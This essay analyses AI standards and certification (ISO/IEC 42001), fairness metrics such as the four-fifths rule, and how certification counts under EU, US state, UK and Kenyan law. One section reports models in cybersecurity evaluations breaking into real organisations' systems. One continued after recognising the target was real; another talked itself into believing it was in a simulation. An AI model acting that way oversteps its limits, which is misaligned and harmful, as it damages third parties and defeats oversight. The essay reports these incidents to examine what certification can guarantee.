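This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is narrow. Roberts and Ziosi don't present their case as representative, and fairness is an especially contested subject. A study of cybersecurity standards might have found less disagreement about values and perhaps the same delays. An ISO research grant supported the work, so the conclusion that ISO should keep a central role calls for some caution, although the paper is critical of ISO's speed.

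The plan also leaves the tests, the hardest part of the job, to institutions whose documents have less formal standing. Some of those institutions are industry groups, so the companies being tested would help write the tests. Roberts and Ziosi found that the standards committees' ties to the safety institutes appeared weak. Even if a consortium revises a benchmark every month, the benchmark may still measure the wrong thing.

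### A certificate and three break-ins

Roberts and Ziosi think formal standards bodies should write standards like ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate means that an outside auditor found suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures in place for the activities it covers. The standard applies to the organisation, not its models, so it sets no maximum rate of harmful outputs.

Some leading developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate that January and described itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to obtain one. Schellman, a private company accredited for this work, issued it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry, created or renewed that October. IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite models, also from Schellman. It reports that the process took under three months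 and found no departures from the standard, which could mean that IBM was already well run or that the standard is easy to meet. Roberts and Ziosi note that Amazon's cloud business also holds a certificate.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists certificates under four other ISO/IEC standards, on information security and privacy. Much also depends on a certificate's scope. According to OpenAI, its information security certificate applies to the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, which serve developers, businesses and universities.

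Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how three of the company's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it was using.

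| Model | What it broke into | What it did when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; the model reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, after publishing a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Reasoned that it must be in a simulation, and continued |
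| Internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The instructions had the kind of gap that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described. They set a goal but no limits on where to look for the hidden text, and each of the three models filled the gap differently. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake, which is the reverse of the mistake that worries testers. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

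Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, a company that did 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of seeing no break-ins. The 65% figure is only a rough guide to how easily a test programme could miss such a problem, because the runs differed and four of the six used the same scenario.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The company had turned off the safeguards that accompany its public models so that it could measure what the models could do, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and when it disclosed the incidents it was still arranging an independent review by METR, an organisation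 that evaluates AI models. But the explanation fits Dobbe's argument quite well, because the fault lay partly in an agreement between two companies about how to set up a computer, and no test of the model alone would have found it.

Anthropic said in 2025 that its certificate gave "independent validation" of a framework for managing risk that included rigorous testing and monitoring. In 2026 it wrote that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A company can therefore hold the certificate and still have a serious failure in testing and monitoring, so customers and officials are mistaken if they read it as evidence that such failures won't happen.

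The contrast does not show that Anthropic broke the standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and a certificate covers only the activities within its scope. It also does not show that Schellman audited badly, since an auditor checks a sample of an organisation's work at certain times. And it can't show that certification is useless, because that would require comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones. Anthropic might have had more incidents without the procedures that the auditor checked.

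Defenders of process standards can also reply that these standards are supposed to work by improvement. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, ISO/IEC 42001 includes requirements for "continually improving" the management system. An organisation is meant to find its failures, correct their causes and have auditors return to check. On this view, an organisation should learn from events like the break-ins, and Anthropic's response looks like the intended process. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and promised wider monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside suppliers. Bisconti and Galisai want something similar for individual AI systems, with the argument for a system's safety updated whenever the provider retrains the model or its conditions of use change.

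The reply is a good one where failures are small and reversible, because a company can learn from them without doing serious harm. It is much weaker where the first failure could be a disaster, and it offers little to people harmed before the company improves. Improvement also depends on someone noticing the failure. The earliest break-ins happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July, in a review it began two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

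## Can one standard settle what counts as fair or acceptable?

The US safety standard for children's car seats runs to over 18,000 words. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), it even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummy's clothes (71 to 82 °C). Regulators can be this exact because almost everyone agrees that the child should survive the crash. Better measurement won't settle a disagreement about what a standard should aim for.

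Suppose a tax authority uses software to look for benefit fraud. An engineer can work out how many honest families the software will accuse for each fraud it catches, and how the numbers change with the settings. But these calculations can't settle how many false accusations are acceptable, or whether they are worse if they fall mostly on immigrants. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority that used a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused about 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. The article attributes the scandal partly to the lack of a published standard for acceptable error, and suggests that such a standard might have forced an earlier correction. That may be right, but someone would still have had to choose the acceptable rate, and a lax choice would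 have harmed the families.

Requirements can also conflict. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, but Just Security points out that the most accurate system may be one that people can't effectively oversee. A test can show how much accuracy a provider would lose by choosing a simpler system, but not whether the loss is worth it.

### Five hundred men and 410 women

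Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 500 men and 410 women. The best-known numerical test for such a tool is the American four-fifths rule, which divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Here the ratio is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82, so the tool passes the test.

The gap is very unlikely to be luck, though. To check, a statistician divides the difference in pass rates by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The overall pass rate is 45.5%, so:

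*z* = (0.50 − 0.41) / √(0.455 × 0.545 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.09 / 0.0223 ≈ 4.0

If the tool's underlying pass rate were the same for men and women, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 20,000 tries. American courts have long been suspicious of gaps larger than two or three standard errors. If women had passed at the men's rate, 90 more of them would have passed.

The two tests disagree because the ratio ignores the number of applicants. If the tool had passed 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.82, but *z* would be only about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in five. Statistical tests do take the number of applicants into account, but with enough applicants even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. With a million applicants of each sex, pass rates of 50.0% and 49.8% would give a *z* of 2.8,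 although few people would think the difference mattered.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. If a tool rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, their pass rates are 98% and 90%. The ratio of those pass rates is a comfortable 0.92, but the tool rejects women at five times the rate of men.

### Four ways to compare the same applicants

Both tests so far compare pass rates. An employer might reply that the tool should be judged by how it treats suitable applicants, and that men and women who apply for a particular job may differ in experience. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 men and 450 of the 1,000 women are suitable. The tool passes 440 of the suitable men and 360 of the suitable women, along with 60 unsuitable men and 50 unsuitable women.

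| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who pass | 50% | 41% |
| Share of suitable applicants who pass | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those who pass who are suitable | 88% | 88% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants who pass | 13% | 9% |

The tool is perfectly fair by the second measure, the equal opportunity measure from Wasi and colleagues' manifest, but not by the first. The last row shows that an unsuitable man is also more likely than an unsuitable woman to get an interview.

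Better engineering would not in general make the rows agree. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a short proof of this. Let *s* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable applicants who pass, and *v* the share of those who pass who are suitable. The share of unsuitable applicants who pass is then:

(*s* / (1 − *s*)) × ((1 − *v*) / *v*) × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for men and women but *s* differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool makes no mistakes of this kind or passes no suitable applicants at all. Someone therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, and also who counts as suitable. If "suitable" means "like the people past managers rated highly", and those managers underrated women, the second row will look fair because the old unfairness is built into the definition.

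### A rule of thumb from 1978

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, sets no numerical threshold for disparities. According to Dan Biddle, who wrote a textbook on testing and discrimination, the four-fifths figure came from a panel that advised California in the early 1970s. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies put the figure into their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies said they would "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Under the guidelines, though, smaller differences may count if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, and larger ones may not count if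 the numbers are small (EEOC, 1978). In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition". They meant it to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and they made an exception for employers who select large numbers of people. The hiring tool, with its 2,000 applicants, could well have fallen under that exception.

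A low ratio does not settle the matter either, because it helps with only the first step of a case under Title VII as Congress amended it in 1991. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have reduced the disparity.

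Courts have treated the rule accordingly. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a hair test used to detect drug use by police officers. About 1.3% of tests on black officers and 0.3% of tests on white officers came back positive, so the ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99. The court still held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, and sent the case on for a decision about whether the test was justified.

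The EEOC's 2023 guidance on AI and other hiring software, *Select Issues*, repeated that passing the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show that a tool was lawful. It also warned employers that they could be liable if a software vendor's assurances about bias turned out to be wrong. The agency took the guidance off its website in January 2025.

The 0.80 minimum is nonetheless now used beyond its original purpose. The same manifest applies it to age, although the 1978 Guidelines expressly do not cover the law against age discrimination.

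### The Guidelines under attack

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that they are unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who are liable for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

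The Office thinks unequal results should matter only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate. Under this reading, an employer would only have to show that a test rationally served a valid business purpose, and anyone challenging the test would have to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparity. The women rejected by the hiring tool would probably struggle to win. Under the Guidelines, once officials had found an adverse impact, the employer would normally have to show with a proper study that the tool measured something relevant to the job. The Office objects to the burden of such studies, some of which have 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

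The opposing view also has a long history. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse a test that keeps black workers out and has little to do with the job, and Congress wrote this type of liability into the statute in 1991. Both sides could agree on every figure in the hiring example and still disagree about whether anyone had discriminated, because they define discrimination differently.

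The Office's opinion does not bind courts. But the Labor Department has rescinded its own version of the Guidelines, effective 26 October 2026. On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of the version that covers private employers. These parts probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC's agenda projected that the rule would be final in November and take effect in January 2027. The existing Guidelines remain in place until the rule takes effect.

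Title VII would stay the same. The EEOC (2026) says it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so it could never have set the legal meaning of discrimination at 80%. *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact claims. A standard built on the 80% rule would contain the same number after the change, but a federal official might do much less with it.

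### The same figures in Europe

EU and UK law have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates indirectly if it applies a practice to everyone, the practice puts women at a "particular disadvantage", and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work has much the same test. A court assessing the hiring tool would have to decide which applicants to compare and whether the gap amounts to a particular disadvantage. It would then consider the employer's reason for using the tool and whether a less harmful method would have worked.

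With 2,000 applicants and a *z* of 4, the women would have a strong case on the first part. British courts have accepted much smaller differences. In the 1990s London Underground introduced a new shift rota for its train operators. All 2,023 men could work it, as could 20 of the 21 women, which gives a ratio of 0.95. The other woman was a single mother who could not fit the shifts around her child. In 1998 the Court of Appeal upheld a tribunal's finding of indirect discrimination, partly because the tribunal was entitled to consider how few women did the job and that far more women than men bring up children alone.

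In another case, judges disagreed about the same figures. UK employees once needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice doubted that the gap was large enough to require justification, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords thought this gap did require justification, but the government won because it had justified the condition.

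The UK's Equality Act does not stop an employer from calculating the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, or a standards body from publishing a document that recommends it. But the employer could not rely on a ratio of 0.82 as a defence, since London Underground lost a case in which the ratio was 0.95. Roberts and Ziosi report an interviewee's claim that a standard following the rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK, which is too strong if taken literally.

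The claim is closer to the truth if the standard tells developers to reach 0.80 by any means. A developer might do this by adding points to women's scores. In the UK that would usually be direct discrimination against men, which employers generally can't justify. The Act allows a preference only in narrow circumstances, such as a choice between equally qualified candidates. The same problem arises in the United States, which in 1991 banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

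### Why fairness resists automation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined the European cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and found no consistent threshold that a programmer could copy. The Court of Justice uses phrases such as "considerably more" and decides what they mean in context. The groups it compares and the evidence it accepts also vary. Wachter and colleagues defend this flexibility. They think it lets judges respond to differences between cases and to changes in society, and that a system designer who hard-codes one measure takes a decision that belongs to a court.

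They also see a problem with leaving everything to courts. European law mostly depends on people noticing that they have been badly treated, but a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated anyone else. An algorithm may also disadvantage people through combinations of data that nobody would associate with sex or race.

"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes standardising the evidence and leaving the verdict to judges. Its measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted. In the hiring example, women are 590 of the 1,090 people rejected, or 54%, and 410 of the 910 accepted, or 45%. The measure is "conditional" because the comparison is repeated within relevant categories.

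Comparing applicants within categories, such as the job they applied for, can make an overall disparity disappear. Suppose the tool screens for two jobs and passes 60% of applicants for the first and 30% for the second, whatever their sex. If about 667 of the men but only 367 of the women apply for the first job, the overall result is again 500 men and 410 women, although there is no gap within either job. An employer would say that this explains the disparity. A critic might ask why so few women applied for the first job, and find that the employer had advertised it mainly to men. The measure gives both sides the same figures to argue about, but it can't show whether the categories are a fair excuse, and Wachter and colleagues do not claim that it can.

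### Three routes for a standards committee

A committee that has to write a standard on fairness can't wait for every such argument to reach a court. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by Johann Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, describes three things the committee could do.

The committee could answer the moral question itself, for example by requiring the hiring tool to meet a ratio of at least 0.80 or to have equal pass rates for suitable applicants. Developers would then know what to do. Laux and colleagues object that standards committees lack the democratic legitimacy for this, because their discussions are technical and tend to exclude the public. Expert members can explain each measure's consequences, but their expertise gives them no special authority to choose between men's and women's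 interests.

A standards body could instead look for an existing consensus and write it down. Laux and colleagues found that one major standards body had usually done this. The approach works when there is a consensus, but otherwise the document tends to stay general or offer several options, and the developer chooses. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a European project on trustworthy AI that was to provide only "example metrics". A vendor could report the row in the table above in which men and women both score 80%, and truthfully say that it had used a recognised measure. Laux and colleagues warn that this creates a false sense of safety.

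They recommend "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the decision would use the results to judge whether the system was acceptable. For the hiring tool, it might require reporting all four rows of the table, the number of applicants and the breakdown by job. A works council, a regulator or a court could then decide. This seems the best of the three routes for a standards committee, because it uses the members' technical knowledge without requiring them to represent the public. The committee would still have to choose what everybody must report.

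### When governments supply the values

Some governments are willing to make the moral choice themselves. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document that turned these duties into numerical requirements.

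The document lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers content that violates core socialist values, such as incitement to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Another covers discrimination, including by sex, ethnicity, belief and age. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy is especially important. A provider has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that spans all 31 risks, along with separate sets of questions that the model should and should not refuse. The minimum results for a manual check are:

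| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last row prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive topic. The model should answer questions on topics including China's political system, history and culture.

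These thresholds are as precise as anything in the car-seat standard, but they don't protect everyone equally. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on sex discrimination, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still reach 90% overall. The committee had to decide how to weigh different harms against each other, but readers can't see that decision from a single pass rate.

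A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, has since replaced the 2024 document and keeps its general approach. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so providers are not formally required to follow it. But the authorities expect an assessment of this kind when a provider registers, and a public chatbot that needs to register can't lawfully launch until it has done so. The standard therefore has most of the effect of a binding rule.

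The United States has tried to change the values in its main AI framework. The first version of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, calls on organisations to prioritise workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. It also lists fairness, including the management of harmful bias, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. It also recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

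By the end of 2025, NIST had not published a revision of its 2023 framework. In March 2025, before the recommendation, *Wired* had reported that new agreements for NIST's outside research partners dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias" instead.

The American and Chinese documents are not equivalent, because the NIST framework is voluntary, contains no pass rates, and does not decide whether a company may launch a chatbot. Supporters of the revision would say that the 2023 text was already political and that they want to make it neutral, but they would then be conceding that the framework contains value judgements. If NIST deleted the passages, a firm could follow the new version faithfully and look for fewer kinds of harm than before, even though the technology had not changed.

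### Can standards leave the threshold to the law?

Defenders of standards can answer much of this well by agreeing that a committee should not decide how much inequality is too much, and should confine itself to methods, records and disclosure. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed took this view and thought standards could offer more general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. Wachter and colleagues' measure and the disclosure route are both consistent with this view.

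Medicine already works roughly like this. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that medical standards also involve difficult value judgements, but are only one part of the system. Regulators approve drugs before doctors can prescribe them, and courts in malpractice cases hear expert witnesses on what was reasonable. If hiring worked the same way, a standard would ensure that the rejected women could obtain reliable data on pass rates, and a tribunal would decide what those rates meant.

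The law may not set a threshold. The AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left even the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. It died in 2025 after critics, according to Just Security, complained that they couldn't assess a law whose rules did not exist yet. When neither the law nor the standard sets a threshold, the provider chooses one. Just Security argues that companies that run AI hiring tools in the United States already do this, because the 1978 Guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests and nobody has replaced them with guidelines designed for machine learning. A court would then naturally start with the companies' own documents.

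The tool may screen applicants for years before a court corrects a bad choice. Legislators could shorten the wait by setting a number themselves, as they do with speed limits. But a single number for fairness would have to suit very different jobs and groups, which is the problem Wachter and colleagues identified.

Procedures also involve value judgements. Even a standard that only requires providers to report pass rates has to specify which groups to compare. Suppose a tool passes 50% of white men, 45% of white women, 45% of black men and 36% of black women, with equal numbers in each group. Women pass at 0.85 times the rate of men, and black applicants at 0.85 times the rate of white applicants, so both comparisons satisfy the four-fifths rule. But black women pass at only 0.72 times the rate of white men. In 1979 the EEOC told employers that they had no obligation to compare such subgroups.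 In 2023 it warned that a tool could break the law through its effect on people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as Asian women. If a standards committee followed the 1979 advice, the provider's report would omit the gap between black women and white men.

Disclosure depends on somebody collecting the data. Besides planning to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, the EEOC has a proposal, at an earlier stage, to rescind their record-keeping requirements, including the duty to keep data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The National Law Review reports that this, together with a plan to end a separate form of workforce reporting, could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data on applicants, although some state and local rules would remain. A woman rejected by the hiring tool could still have the right to sue under Title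 VII, but she might have no way to find out that the tool had passed 500 men and only 410 women.

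## What does the same certificate mean in different legal systems?

Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells the same version to employers in the EU, Texas, Colorado, the UK and Kenya. In each place the tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women, and the vendor has a test report on file with those figures. How much the rejected women can do about it depends heavily on where they applied.

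Texas has a safe harbour for firms that follow a recognised framework. Colorado passed one and repealed it before it took effect. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025 but had no AI statute at the end of that year. Its data protection office opened only in 2020 and covers every industry.

| Setting | Legal role of the certificate | Who checks the tool | Who can stop its use | What a rejected applicant can learn | What she can claim |
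|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No presumption; supporting evidence at most | The vendor before sale, public authorities afterwards | Market surveillance and data protection authorities | That the employer used the tool, and its role in the decision | Compensation under equality law; a complaint to the authority |
| Texas | Can support a defence against the attorney general | Nobody before use | A court | Nothing under the AI act | Discrimination under older federal and state law |
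| Colorado (from January 2027) | No defence | Nobody before use | A court | The tool's role, and the types and sources of data behind it | Discrimination, against both employer and developer |
| UK | Supporting evidence at most | Nobody before use; the data regulator can audit | The data regulator or a court | Her own data, and more if no human took part | Indirect discrimination in an employment tribunal |
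| Kenya | Supporting evidence at most | Nobody before use; the data regulator can audit | The data regulator or a court | Her own data, and notice if no human took part | Discrimination in the employment court |

The standard is voluntary in all five, and none of these rules gives her the right to see the pass rates for men and women before she sues.

### The wrong kind of risk for Brussels

In the EU, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no presumption of conformity, because the European standards bodies would first have to adopt the standard and the Commission would have to reference it. International standards can go through both steps. ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, did so with a European annex that matches its clauses to EU law.

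Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared international AI standards with the AI Act in 2023, and in 2024 described what the European standards would need. One problem was that ISO and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO's risk management guidelines define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

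The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the hiring tool. A vendor assessing the risk to its business could rate the gap as low risk, because applicants rarely find out about it and no customer has complained. If the vendor assesses the risk to applicants instead, it has to count the 90 additional women who would have passed at the men's rate.

Soler Garrido and colleagues also pointed out that the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system, not just to the organisation behind it. Some of the international documents offer guidance where the law needs requirements that an assessor can check. ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately lets a firm leave out controls from the standard's list if it explains why. The standard partly matches the Act because it requires the firm to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, but the firm sets its own criteria for acceptable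 risk.

The vendor therefore has more work to do before it can sell in the EU, although it can reuse much of its paperwork. The AI Act's main duties for hiring tools start to apply on 2 December 2027. From then, a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, can demand the vendor's documentation and order the tool off the market.

Under the Act, the employer has to tell the applicant that it is using the tool. She can ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a recruiter made the final choice. She can also complain to the authority, but the Act gives her no compensation.

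A rejected applicant who wants compensation must rely on equality law, under which the employer must disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. Those facts can be hard to get. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, was rejected twice by a German company without an interview. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, although its refusal to disclose anything could count as one sign of discrimination. The vendor's test report would help such an applicant far more than its certificate, but the AI Act does not entitle her to a copy of the report.

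### Texas: a defence with little to defend against

Of the five, only Texas gives a firm a legal defence for following a framework. From 1 January 2026, under the Texas Legislature's (2025) *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a firm is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. The act names NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, and also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework. A vendor whose tool only ranks applicants would probably rely on the second option and present its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

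The certificate is not enough by itself, since the firm must also have found the violation. It may also be unnecessary, because a firm that discovers a violation through testing or customer feedback has the same defence without following any framework. The defence does not expressly require the firm to fix what it found, but a separate provision gives firms 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue.

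The defence hardly matters for this tool. Texas prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A vendor that never meant to disadvantage women has therefore not violated the act, whether or not it holds a certificate. Penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

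The applicant gets almost nothing from this act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, though licensing agencies can impose some sanctions. The act creates an online complaint form for "consumers", but its definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context. The duty to disclose the use of AI applies to government agencies and health care, so a private employer doesn't have to tell her about the tool.

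She can still sue under Title VII, because a state can't remove a federal right. If her case gets past the early stages, she can demand the employer's data through the court. A certificate does not stop such a case. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age claims go ahead as a collective action. The following month Workday, which denies discriminating, announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate could help show that Workday manages AI carefully, but the age claims depend on what its software did to older applicants.

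Other safe harbours do more to limit the rights of people who are harmed. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001, a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches. A company that failed to protect a customer's data can defeat her lawsuit by showing that it followed the standard.

### Colorado without its safe harbour

Colorado's 2024 AI act treated the same certificate much more generously. It named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in an affirmative defence, meaning one the firm has to prove. According to *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, the firm had to follow a framework and also take specified measures to discover and correct violations. Other frameworks qualified if they were at least as demanding as the act or if the attorney general designated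 them, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

The state replaced that act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, so we can't know whether the defence would have made hiring tools fairer. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, advises companies that built compliance programmes to qualify for the defence to keep them as good practice, though doing so no longer brings a legal benefit.

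The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and focuses on disclosure. Unlike the Texas act, it expressly covers job applicants. An employer that uses the tool to help make a decision must give notice beforehand. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The applicant can ask which tool and version the employer used, who developed it, and what kinds of personal data it used.

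She can also correct wrong facts, such as a missing year of experience, but not the score the tool gave her. She can ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the state adopted on 19 November 2026, a company that refuses such a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

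These rights would help an applicant whose file contained an error. They are less useful against a pattern across applicants, because a woman can receive an accurate explanation of her own rejection without learning that women passed less often than men.

If she finds evidence of a pattern, the new act makes clear that state anti-discrimination law applies to both the employer and the developer, and that a court should divide fault between them. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. But the act gives her no new right to sue, so if an employer ignores the notice rules, only the attorney general can act.

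For now, the attorney general can't act either. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. The state agreed to a court order that temporarily bars enforcement of both that act and its replacement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the state can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Jones Walker notes that the order also covers violations before that date, so the attorney general may never pursue them. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even this narrower act.

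Enforcement may be light even after the order ends. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, though the law is in effect for only half of that year. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that this promise doesn't bind the state and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around; applicants can't rely on it either.

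### Britain and Kenya: similar claims, different backing

The UK has no general AI statute, so ISO/IEC 42001 has no special legal status there. The women could bring an indirect discrimination claim in an employment tribunal. As in the EU, once the facts suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, and would then try to justify using the tool. A certificate might show that the vendor was careful, but not that this employer needed the tool.

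UK data protection law entitles a job applicant to a copy of her data. If the employer made a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement, she can also obtain information about the decision, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These extra rights do not apply if a recruiter genuinely considered her application, even if the recruiter relied heavily on the tool's ranking. In Colorado and the EU, she may still have a right to an explanation when a human makes the decision.

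The UK's data regulator can order an employer to stop processing applicants' data, which would effectively stop the employer from using the tool. In November 2024 the regulator published the results of audits of companies that provide AI recruitment software, with nearly 300 recommendations. The audits found practices that applicants could hardly have discovered on their own. Some tools had let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others had guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names.

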